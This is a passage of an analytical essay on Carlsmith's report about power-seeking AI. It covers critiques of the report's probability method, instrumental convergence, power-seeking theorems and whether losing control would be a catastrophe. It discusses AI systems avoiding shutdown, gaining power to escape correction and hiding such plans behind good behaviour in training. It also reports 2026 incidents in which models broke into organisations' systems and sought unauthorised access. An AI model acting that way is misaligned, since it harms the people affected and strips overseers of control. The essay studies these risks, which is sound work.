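Soares argued in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the numbers might mostly reflect the length of the list. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability near one half, so the total for n premises will be near 1 in 2<sup>n</sup>. This is about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

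Soares also tried both lists. On the three-premise version, his quick estimates of 85%, 95% and 95% gave 77%. On the six-premise version, his estimates of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% gave 69%. The same beliefs produced a total eight percentage points lower on the longer list. Soares expected the drop, which makes this a poor experiment, but he wasn't trying to make the totals match.

Rewording the premises positively did not answer the objection, Soares wrote, because it left survival as the easy outcome, the one that needs only a single thing to go right. The proper test was to describe survival, too, as something that needs several things at once. For humanity to reach 2070 alive, for example, we might need:

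- at least 20 years to prepare,
- the technical problem of alignment to be pretty easy, and
- a research culture that takes alignment seriously and is competent at it.

A cautious person might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. These figures, which were not Soares's own, showed how easily moderate-looking numbers can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that everything depends on whether survival needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve the problem if it is easy. He also thought that some arguments require more separate things to happen than others. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The skill lies in finding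 the steps an argument actually has. If one cause would make several steps likely, that cause should itself be a premise, as Trump's talent for campaigning should have been in Silver's forecast.

For AI, Carlsmith's candidates for a common cause were very rapid progress, a generally incompetent civilisation, and Yudkowsky being right in general. He thought the difficulty of alignment had little to do with when people could build APS systems or how well people would respond. The main link he saw was evidential, because if events bore out some of Yudkowsky's claims, one should trust the others more.

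Soares doubted that many AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising his probability of disempowerment to link it more closely to damage on that scale. He later said disempowerment was among the premises whose probabilities he had raised. He conceded much less about routes the premises might leave out. Almost any story of an AI takeover includes enormous damage and the loss of human control, so the likeliest omissions were cases with weak incentives or easy alignment, and he didn't think these came close to half the risk.

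Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, explained a similar complaint with an analogy to board games. Good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they would be fairly confident of winning. For AI, a win condition might be that the major developers have agreed to slow down and are using safer systems to watch for dangerous ones. Carlsmith's premises instead lead readers to ask how a particular system might take over, and Lifland thought they would then underestimate how hard it is to reach a state in which nobody deploys such a system.

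If each of 20 developers has a 95% chance of never deploying a system that takes over, and their chances are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid it is only 36%. The chances would not be independent in practice, since developers copy one another's methods and a good safety technique could protect them all. Still, a reader who pictures one careful company will probably put the chance of avoiding takeover well above 36%.

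Carlsmith agreed that the report could have said more about the need for a state in which no developer deploys such a system. But he objected that "win conditions" cover too much else, such as people misusing AI that works as intended, or disasters unrelated to AI. Critch and Tsimerman (2025) show how broad the question becomes in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. They sort the ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans into five types, according to whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, whether it is a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. They point out that humanity must prevent all five to survive. Only part of the taxonomy concerns power-seeking AI, so a forecaster could accept all of it and still agree with Carlsmith's 5%.

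A list of things that must go right can be abused in the same way as a list of things that must go wrong. In the dialogue about the 24 parts, a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change once AI is stronger than humans, and that nobody could prepare for all of them. The other character replies that the same reasoning could have "proved" that no program would paint good pictures, since it would have to learn hands, birds, composition and colour. Programs did learn to paint, because these problems were not independent. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes a similar point about alternative routes to disaster. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one, so anyone who can keep thinking of routes can make disaster look likely.

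### One reader, two totals

A reader could find Carlsmith's three-premise version reasonable at 65%, 35% and 20%, and find Soares's illustrative 50%, 75% and 60% equally reasonable. Carlsmith's numbers multiply to a 4.6% chance of catastrophe. Soares's multiply to a 22.5% chance of avoiding it, which leaves a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. The reader would contradict themselves even though no single probability looks strange.

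The trouble comes from the futures that each list leaves out. When the reader multiplies Carlsmith's premises and stops there, they treat every future in which a premise fails as safe. When they multiply Soares's conditions, they treat every future in which a condition is missing as fatal. Let s be the chance of surviving with at least one condition missing, and suppose for simplicity that survival is certain if all three hold. Then

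P(survival) = 0.225 + 0.775 × s.

To agree with the 4.6%, the reader would have to set s at 94%. To keep the 77.5%, they would have to believe that catastrophe is 76% likely even if one of Carlsmith's premises is false. If they think s is about one half, the risk is 39%, far from both original estimates.

Neither Carlsmith nor Soares makes this calculation, but it shows where they disagree. Carlsmith replies that survival may not need all three things, which amounts to claiming that s is well above zero. Someone could carefully estimate every premise on either list without ever having to estimate s.

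### Comparing products with direct estimates

If long lists of premises push people's totals down, multiplying their premise probabilities should give a lower figure than asking them for the overall probability directly. The reviewers' figures are not very useful for checking this. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise, and eight of them stated an overall probability within about a percentage point of the product. Those eight probably got their overall figure by multiplying, and Lifland wrote the multiplication out.

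The exception is Kokotajlo, whose premises multiply to 44% although his overall estimate was 65%. These figures are consistent if the 65% includes other routes to catastrophe and he thinks catastrophe is about 38% likely when at least one premise fails. But the question, as reproduced in Lifland's review, covers only "scenarios where all of 1-6 are true". If Kokotajlo was answering that question, other routes are irrelevant and his numbers are inconsistent. A small change would reconcile them, such as raising his typical premise from 87% to 93%. The gap doesn't show whether he should raise the premises or lower the total.

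The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median for the whole chain was 1%. This fivefold gap isn't necessarily another case of the same effect, because the median for the whole chain can differ from the product of the premise medians even when every forecaster is consistent. Here is an invented example with two premises.

| Forecaster | First premise | Second premise, given the first | Both |
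|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The medians for the two premises multiply to 4%, a quarter of the median total, even though nobody has made a mistake. The superforecasters may also have rounded. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely might write 1% without considering whether 0.2% would be closer. To detect the fallacy, one would have to compare the product of each superforecaster's premise estimates with that person's direct estimate.

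Some evidence suggests that the effect is small. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest on AI forecasting, draws on a survey of 42 people interested in the subject. Their overall estimates roughly matched the products of their answers about the individual steps. But some of them may have reached their overall estimates by multiplying those answers, as the reviewers seem to have done.

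### Other ways to divide the problem

Hadshar presents much the same argument in four steps. Some AI systems become capable enough to threaten humanity, some of those have the wrong goals, some of those seek power, and the result is an existential catastrophe. This version has no separate step for incentives, but it does have one for power-seeking, which Carlsmith includes in his definition of practical PS-misalignment.

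A later exchange on an online forum touched on whether incentives belong on the list at all. One critic mocked Carlsmith for giving only an 80% chance that "anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another participant, who agreed that the report suffers from the multiple-stage fallacy, pointed out that the critic had misstated the premise. It requires strong incentives, not just someone trying, and it concerns APS systems, which are a narrower category than agentic AI. The critic accepted the correction.

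The participant's credence was about 90%, though 95% also seemed possible. A third person immediately offered to bet against such a low figure, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. The participant had meant a larger incentive, and one that existed when people could first build APS systems, by which time some other kind of AI might be more competitive. None of them could say exactly what Carlsmith meant by "strong". If it means what the third person suggested, the premise is close to certain, and a forecaster who gives it 80% out of caution lowers the final probability by about a fifth for no good reason. If it means something more demanding, the premise is uncertain, but catastrophe could also happen if the premise were false.

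Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, three philosophers, start from survival instead. They describe four "survival stories": AI never becomes extremely powerful because progress hits a technical barrier, people ban its development, people align it with human values, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed if all four fail. If each had an 80% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%. (The 80% is only an illustration.)

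Cappelen and colleagues also multiply probabilities, but an incomplete list makes their product an upper bound on the risk, whereas Carlsmith's is a lower bound. Theirs is an upper bound because other routes to survival may exist, as their critic Leonard Dung argued. His example was a world with many superhuman AI systems, in which the aligned ones restrain the rest. In their reply, they were happy to add this as a fifth story. If it also had an 80% chance of failing, their risk estimate would fall from 41% to 33%. They compared their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, a list that might miss something but probably not much.

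The two bounds can't be combined into a range for the true risk, because Cappelen and colleagues consider thousands of years and Carlsmith considers only the period up to 2070.

*Dissolving AI Risk* keeps Carlsmith's structure, with small changes to fit the contest's question, but replaces each single credence with the range of survey answers. A computer picks one person's answer at random for each step, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. The results are very uneven because one low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't make up for it. The risk was below 3% in about half the runs and 50% or more in about 5%. The essay's headline figure is 1.6%, compared with 18.7% from the survey's average answers.

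The uneven spread is informative, but the 1.6% is a doubtful guide to what anyone should believe. It is an average of the odds that gives great weight to very low values, and one commenter questioned whether it was the right average to use. Suppose the risk is either 0.1% or 40%, and you think the two are equally likely. Your credence in catastrophe should be about 20%, because that is how often you would expect it across many such situations, but the essay's method gives 2.5%. Picking each answer from a different person also removes any correlation between the answers, so a run can combine one person's pessimism about alignment with another's confidence that the world would cope.

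In a companion essay, the same writer changed the structure instead. Carlsmith's premises don't explicitly include the possibility that researchers completely solve alignment before a catastrophe can happen, so the writer modelled which would come first, using uncertain dates from a survey. The typical respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, in the mid-2050s and a solution in 2060, but the dates were so uncertain that the solution often came first in the model. This change alone cut the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. Soares and Lifland thought Carlsmith's list made the risk look too small, but a better list could also lower the estimate.

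### Should anyone put numbers on this at all?

Yudkowsky advised against the whole method, which he said he had never used. Thorstad doubted that the exercise made methodological sense but still gave numbers for all six premises. That is reasonable, since one can answer a question without thinking the answer is worth much. But if his doubt is justified, his 0.00002% estimate gives little reason to feel safe.

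A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum contrasted Carlsmith's method with that of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who tends to take one simple argument and examine it from every side until he finds a flaw. The commenter suspected that Carlsmith, by turning an argument into six steps with probabilities, had made his task harder and lost the means of catching mistakes. A single counterexample is enough to refute an argument that is supposed to be valid, but it is much less clear how to treat an exception to a step with a probability of 65%.

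Carlsmith answered that the method was probably not the real source of disagreement. He doubted that many people would accept his credences for the premises but reject his total and blame the multiplication. The reviews mostly support him, since Soares and Kokotajlo gave much higher figures for particular premises as well as for the total. However, Soares suspected that even those figures were too low because of how the question was divided. If so, the method and the disagreement are hard to separate.

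### Is the list a hard core?

Nobody seems to have asked whether the list is protected, so applying the four tests to it is original analysis. Carlsmith has not decided to protect the list. He says the premises divide the problem into "chunks" that feel roughly right to him, and he has argued for several of the premises. He published a shorter list alongside the long one, and he told Soares he hoped to work on versions built around common causes.

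Carlsmith's responses to criticism are more suggestive. When critics of a draft raised the multiple-stage fallacy, he added an appendix. When Soares criticised the separation of damage from disempowerment, he considered changing the credence in disempowerment. When he came to think that the total probability was too low, he raised several credences and kept all six premises. Each time he kept the list and changed, or considered changing, something else, as one would expect if the credences were its protective belt. But two of Yudkowsky's three charges are about how people choose credences, so the credences were the right thing to change. Only the third charge, the neglect of other routes, concerns the list itself. Carlsmith answered that those routes carry a small share of the risk, and no evidence so far shows that he was wrong. To conclude that he protects the list, one would need to see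 him keep it unchanged after such evidence had appeared.

Someone can clearly give up the list of premises without leaving the programme. Soares thinks the danger is far greater than Carlsmith did and prefers to describe it differently, and Hadshar uses four steps. Cappelen and colleagues say that their division of the possibilities is a tool that others may refine, and there is no obvious reason someone worried about power-seeking AI couldn't say the same about Carlsmith's list.

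The list is most like a hard core in that it guides new work. A search of forum archives done for *Dissolving AI Risk* found eleven models of AI risk with explicit steps and probabilities. One was Carlsmith's, and the other ten were reviews of it that changed his numbers without significantly changing his steps. The superforecasters and the 42 people in the survey also answered nearly the same questions. But the reason given in *Dissolving AI Risk* for using Carlsmith's steps is practical: there was no other published model to choose from. People who keep a list for that reason can drop it as soon as someone offers a better one.

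## The claims that carry no number, and the moral premise

Soares and Hadshar both described the danger from AI without using Carlsmith's six premises, but both kept the idea behind them, that machines much better than people at planning might take control from them. Carlsmith sets out this idea in his background picture without estimating its probability. If the argument has a hard core, this picture is a likelier candidate than the six premises. The last premise, that losing control would be an existential catastrophe, is also a candidate because, although Carlsmith gives it a probability, it is partly a moral judgement that no event could simply show to be false.

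### The background picture

People have built Tokyo and dug the Bingham Canyon Mine, and no other species has done anything similar. Carlsmith thinks this is largely because people are better at planning, learning and communicating, and that machines could one day be much better than people at all three. For example, a neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. He concludes that intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force, and that building agents much more intelligent than humans is playing with fire.

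He also hypothesizes that agents that plan well and understand their situation will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their objectives. Radioactive contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but these agents would also have reason to resist the people trying to contain them.

Carlsmith calls one argument for caution "suggestive, but far from airtight". Some writers argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building anything more intelligent than themselves. But chimpanzees are cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have some control over the machines they build. Carlsmith grants that culture and technology may explain human dominance better than individual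 intelligence does, and that the account needs more detail than he gives it.

The picture affects the final estimate through three of the premises. If flawed objectives rarely led to power-seeking, building practically PS-aligned systems would be fairly easy, since most flaws would not matter. If superior planning brought little power, misaligned systems would probably not do a trillion dollars of damage. If those systems didn't resist correction, people could switch them off after the first disaster. The picture has no probability of its own, so a reader who doubts it has to lower the credences in alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. Halving all three would cut Carlsmith's total to an eighth, from 5.1% to 0.6%.

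Several writers, including Garfinkel, had suggested by 2019 that the arguments for existential risk from AI were drifting. Carlsmith sees some drift, but says that for him the "basic thrust" has been "pretty constant": advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were problematic, they might have default incentives to disempower humans. He is less concerned than some earlier writers with a sudden jump in AI's abilities or one system dominating the world, and he tries not to rely on the assumption that AI systems maximise a mathematical function. One would expect such changes if the basic thrust were a hard core and the details its protective belt.

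The same ideas appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. According to *IABIED Book Review*, its core claims include that general intelligence is powerful and that a misaligned superintelligence would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares share much of Carlsmith's view but disagree with him about the probabilities. They expect extinction by default, while his last estimate for 2070 was "more than 10%". But a claim can also stay unchanged for years because nobody has found good evidence against it.

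### What instrumental convergence says exactly

The hypothesis about power is the part of the picture that Carlsmith states most carefully. His version has two conditions and a conclusion:

- An APS system is less than fully aligned, so there is at least one physically possible input on which it would behave in a misaligned way.
- In at least some such cases, it is making strategically aware plans to achieve flawed objectives.
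- Carlsmith then expects, "in general and by default", that the system will also fall short of full PS-alignment: some possible input would lead it to seek power in unintended ways.

Carlsmith calls this an empirical claim and imagines an exception. The program that sends electricity to only one of two towns might plan cleverly to do that but never consider plans that involve gaining power. He thinks it would be great news if such systems proved easy to train, though he suspects that getting a planner to overlook something so useful would be "a delicate dance".

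His main argument is that power is useful, but he also cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders learned to take control of blocks and ramps, although OpenAI rewarded them only for staying out of sight. He also answers the objection that most people don't seem very power-hungry. Few people would devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, he says, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. On this view, whether an agent seeks power depends partly on how easily the agent can get it.

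The conclusion is weaker than the argument needs, because the premise about alignment difficulty concerns inputs that systems would actually receive. A system could be less than fully PS-aligned because of one strange input that nobody ever gives it. Carlsmith later told a critic in an online discussion that instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of the report. He still found the claim reasonable, but said that predicting power-seeking in practice also requires judging how well people can control a system's objectives, abilities and circumstances. For systems that could not take over very easily, he saw no clean argument, mostly a list of difficulties that become more worrying as takeover gets easier.

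The claim's wording also makes it hard to refute. No amount of testing can cover every physically possible input, and "by default" allows for exceptions. Carlsmith says he tried to define planning and strategic awareness so that predictions of power-seeking would be valid. If a system with flawed objectives ignored an easy chance to gain power, a defender could say that it was not planning, or that its dislike of power was one of its objectives. Defenders of the conjecture about flat-faced solids did much the same when they said that a picture frame was not a proper solid. Carlsmith himself warns that people may switch between weaker and stronger versions of these concepts, and he lists this part of the argument among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

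### Garfinkel's door and toy car

In his answers to Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel wrote that he found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the argument. He accepted that, for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best possible plan would involve harmful steps to gain power, but he doubted that we could learn much from this about the systems people would actually build.

He imagined training a system to avoid both violence and doors marked "FIRE EXIT". The trainers penalise anything close to violence in many situations, but the training environment has only one fire exit. In a new building, the system remains peaceful but walks through the fire exits. It is misaligned but does not seek power, even if it notices the option, because it can consider a violent plan and rate it very badly.

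His other example is a toy car that can keep its engine off, or turn it on and then choose among many speeds. Nearly every objective about where the car goes would favour turning the engine on. But if people penalise the car for turning it on, it will quickly learn to keep the engine off. Adding a thousand more speeds would greatly increase the number of objectives that favour turning the engine on, but would not make the training harder.

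Carlsmith found both examples useful. He suggested that a flaw in a rule about how to act, such as ignoring fire exits, may be less likely to lead to power-seeking than a flaw in the outcome a system pursues. His claim covers both kinds of flaw, and he agreed that it needed to be clearer on this point. He said that one of his main sources of optimism was the hope that training against power-seeking might work. But he worried that trainers would reward good behaviour that came from a plan to gain power later, or that a system trained not to murder people would remove them some other way, such as by freezing them.

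With the toy car, the trainers can see exactly the act they want to prevent. Garfinkel and Carlsmith therefore disagree mainly about how well such training would work on a system that is harder to observe. Researchers can study that question, but counting the objectives that favour power does not answer it.

### Thorstad's stronger claim

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one:

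- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Far fewer people want to rule the world than want to be paid. He argues that Carlsmith's case needs the third claim, and that defences of instrumental convergence mostly support the first.

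Thorstad doubts that the usual examples of flawed objectives close this gap. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that we can't assume a superintelligent machine would interpret its instructions so crudely.

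This is evidence that GPT-4o understands why the plan is wrong, but not that a system will act on that understanding while working on a task. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems in 2026 could presumably have explained why people shouldn't do that. But they showed no sign of wanting to disempower humanity, so the break-ins don't provide the missing evidence for Thorstad's third claim.

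Carlsmith could also reply that no single system has to want control of the world. In his answers for Open Philanthropy to another reviewer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, he imagined many powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems keep one another in check, but people can no longer compete with any of them. Humans disempowered chimpanzees in a similar way, without any one human setting out to do it. Such a scenario makes the third claim easier to satisfy, because many moderate grabs for power could add up to a catastrophic one. But Carlsmith still needs a reason to expect so many systems to take power at people's expense.

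### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who count a situation as giving an agent more power if it leaves the agent better able to earn rewards later. For an agent in state s, they define

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V*(s) − R(s)).

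Here R(s) is the reward for being in the current state, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent would collect from then on if it always acted optimally. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The average is over the different rewards the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

A small example, not taken from the theorem's source, shows how this works. A robot can switch itself off for good or walk to either of two spots. Once at a spot, it can only stay or move to the other. Suppose the rewards for being off and for standing at each spot are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. In four of the six possible orders, the 3 belongs to one of the spots, so the robot does best by staying on. Its power averages about 2.67 at either spot and 2 when it is off. With nine spots and ten different rewards, staying on would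 be best in nine orders out of ten.

Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose one state offers every option that another does, perhaps under different labels. Then at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards give the first state more power than the second as give it less. They prove a similar result about which action is best, and conclude that agents will tend to avoid being shut down.

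Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as trying to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but they argue for this only briefly. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds that intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but he argues that disempowering humans might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

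Thorstad also shows how to reverse the theorem's result by replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, where the agent can do many harmless things, such as counting sheep, but which it can never leave. Three kinds of sheep would be enough in the small example, because Dreamland would then contain three of the five states outside the starting point, and so the best reward in three fifths of the possible orders. This is an easy way to make agents harmless if the theorem predicts how they behave. But if they would recognize the trick and avoid Dreamland, we can't predict what they will do by counting options.

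His most serious objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has. Even if most rearrangements of those rewards would favour something else, that does not show that the agent could easily have had one of them instead. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with the two numbers swapped would rob her, but it is not just luck that he isn't that person, because upbringing does not pick values at random, and neither does training. Garfinkel makes the same point with a toy car, where adding speeds changes the count but leaves the training as easy as before.

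In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes related complaints about this theorem and an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. In that model, an agent moves resources out of regions of the universe it does not care about and into regions it does. The result threatens people only if the agent doesn't care about the region where they live, and the two sides disagree about whether it would care. Thorstad also points out that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, although their actions will affect which rewards the systems end up with.

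These criticisms show that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which could still be true. They also weaken Carlsmith's argument only slightly, because he mentions an early version of Turner's result only in a footnote, as a formal version of a similar argument.

### A seventh premise

Instrumental convergence could have its own credence. Garfinkel pointed out to Open Philanthropy that Carlsmith's version leads one to ask both how likely an APS system is to be misaligned at all and how likely a misaligned one is to seek power in unintended ways. He would have preferred to ask directly how likely an APS system is to seek power in unintended ways. Carlsmith agreed that this might be better, and that the traditional route through flawed objectives might be "unnecessarily circuitous".

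A useful seventh premise would concern the inputs that systems actually receive: most APS systems with flawed objectives would seek power in unintended ways when used. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that someone gives this a credence of 80%, and thinks alignment difficulty would be only 10% likely if it were false. To keep Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty overall, they need a credence x if it is true, where

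0.8 × x + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4, so x = 47.5%.

Adding the 80% to the list without changing the 40% would count the same doubt twice, because the 40% already reflects the chance that the new premise is false. The total would wrongly fall from 5.1% to 4.1%.

With these numbers, refuting the new premise would cut the credence in alignment difficulty to 10% and the total to 1.3%, or lower if the later credences also fell. But if alignment is difficult, the probability of the new premise rises to 0.8 × 0.475 ÷ 0.4, or 95%. Anyone estimating high-impact failures and disempowerment already assumes that alignment is difficult, which makes the new premise nearly certain, and this is one way a claim without a number can go unnoticed.

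Evidence could lower the 80%. Researchers could take ten systems known to have flawed objectives, give each a realistic chance to gain useful power, and count how many try. Suppose each system has an 80% chance of trying if the premise is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If only three of the ten tried, that result would be 256 times as likely if the premise were false as if it were true, and a credence of 80% would fall to 1.5%. A real experiment would be less decisive, because a few companies build most such systems in similar ways, and some systems can tell when they are being tested. Still, a few such results should worry a defender of the picture, and someone who wrote the premise down beforehand could not easily explain them away.

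### Is the picture a hard core?

The picture does well on two of the four tests. A person who decided that planning ability brings little power, or that power is of little use to a planner with flawed objectives, would have no obvious reason to keep working on power-seeking AI. It also guides research. Evaluators check whether systems copy themselves, acquire resources or avoid shutdown, because a power-seeking system would be expected to do these things.

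Some evidence suggests that adherents of this picture direct criticism away from it. Carlsmith's assumptions about sudden progress differ from those of earlier writers, and he raised his credences when they conflicted with his fear of such machines, but he kept the picture both times. Turner, in a *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, doubts that an exchange among well-known AI researchers around 2019 significantly changed anybody's mind. Carlsmith's definitions are so flexible that a determined person could probably defend the picture for decades.

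The evidence against a hard core is better. Carlsmith gives reasons for the picture, names observations that would reassure him, and has conceded to critics that his case for instrumental convergence was weak. Most of the criticism so far has been that supporters have not proved the claim, and someone can accept that and still think the claim probable. Showing that supporters protect the claim by decision would take a run of evidence against it, such as capable systems with flawed objectives that repeatedly pass up chances to gain power, and supporters who explain away each result. The 2026 incidents, in which models sought money and unauthorised access, did not test supporters in this way.

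### Would losing control be a catastrophe?

Carlsmith assigns the last premise 95% without relying on a human right to rule. He thinks sharing power with AI systems may eventually be right, and that some of them may come to have just claims to political rights. But he wants people to make that choice deliberately, once they understand it better, rather than have AI systems they no longer control make it for them.

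One reason to give the premise a lower credence is that very intelligent systems might discover the right values and act on them. Carlsmith doubts this, because a machine programmed to lose at chess would not realize it ought to win if you made it more intelligent. He finds it harder to judge whether intelligent systems would learn to cooperate for practical reasons, or whether their experiences might make their future a good one.

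Aschenbrenner gave the premise 50%. He told Open Philanthropy that people would fight hard against a system with terrible objectives and probably win, so a system that did take over would be more likely to have objectives that were only slightly wrong. For example, it might maximise economic output and neglect opera. He compared this outcome to a political party you dislike winning an election. He also thought an AI might have better values than people do, since evolution produced human morality despite being a crude process.

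Carlsmith replied that in most futures where the first five premises are true, people would have wanted to stop the takeover and been unable to. He also doubted that slightly wrong objectives would lead to a good future, because pursuing economic output to the extreme would probably break the link between output and human welfare. As for better values, he thought the right values for people depend on what people happen to care about, and he would not expect a system trained to maximise clicks on a website, for example, to share them.

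This disagreement is partly factual. Researchers could learn a lot about what objectives AI systems acquire, and whether systems trained in different ways come to value similar things. It is also partly moral. For example, two people might agree that there is a 30% chance that the systems in control would have only slightly flawed objectives, and a 20% chance that this would be a catastrophe. In the other 70% of cases, the systems want something alien to us. One person thinks this has a 95% chance of being a catastrophe, while the other, who thinks an alien civilisation might be as valuable as ours, says 40%.

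- First person: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 72.5%
- Second person: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 34%

If they then learned that the systems' objectives were alien, their credences would move further apart, to 95% and 40%, even though both had responded correctly to the evidence.

### Can anyone bet on a moral judgement?

Someone could know every fact about the future and still not know whether the last premise was true. Two people could hear the same account of a comfortable life under machine control in 2100 and disagree about whether humanity had lost most of what mattered. The definition of existential catastrophe leaves room for disagreement too. Carlsmith notes that if the term meant any large fall in the expected value of the future, learning that the universe is smaller than we thought could count as one.

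The 95% therefore cannot be scored against an outcome, as an ordinary forecast can. It is still a credence, because people can be unsure about a moral question and become more or less sure. Aschenbrenner might persuade someone that human civilisation is worse than they had assumed, and that losing it would matter less. A philosopher might persuade them that preventing future people from existing harms nobody. Thorstad lists this among the ways to reject the premise, along with the claims that our descendants might suffer or that whatever replaced us might be wiser. As a reviewer, he had nevertheless given the premise 98%, although his estimate for the whole argument was one of the lowest.

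The superforecasters' median was 40%, but Carlsmith was less inclined to defer to them here because he considered the question substantially one of philosophy or ethics. That is partly reasonable, since a good record of forecasting elections and wars is no sign of moral insight. The philosophers among the reviewers who answered were closer to his view. But the premise also depends on what the machines would do with the world, and the superforecasters deserve some deference on that question. We can't tell from their 40% how much of the disagreement was about facts.

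Replacing the 95% with 40% would lower Carlsmith's original total from 5.1% to 2.2%, and Aschenbrenner's 50% would give 2.7%. The first five premises would still imply a 5.4% chance that humans permanently lose control, which many people would want to prevent whether or not it counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Is the moral premise a hard core?

One reason to call the last premise a hard core is that it is hard to test. No observation could refute the moral part, and Carlsmith discounted the largest body of disagreement with his 95% estimate partly because the question was moral. His definitions also exclude some of the favourable cases. Garfinkel asked Open Philanthropy about the world of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson in which computer emulations of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that the answer depended on whether the emulations counted as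 human and how far people had intended the change. If people chose to hand over power and it went well, he could say that this was not the disempowerment he had in mind. Excluding such cases would make the last premise safer but the premise about disempowerment less likely, so it would not raise the total probability.

A claim can be hard to test without being protected. Carlsmith declined to defer in one instance, but that does not establish a policy. He admits he hardly thought about this premise, invites readers to use their own definition of existential catastrophe, and told Aschenbrenner he wanted to think more about how much of a future's value depends on getting its values exactly right.

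The premise also does poorly on the other two tests. Someone could reject it and still study how to keep control of AI because they don't want to lose that control. Accepting it doesn't make someone an adherent either, since Thorstad gave it a higher credence than Carlsmith did but rejects the argument. The premise gives people a reason to care about research on power-seeking AI, but little help in deciding which experiment to run next. If it belongs to a hard core, it is more likely to be that of existential risk research as a whole, since people who study asteroids and pandemics also need to assume that humanity's future is worth protecting.
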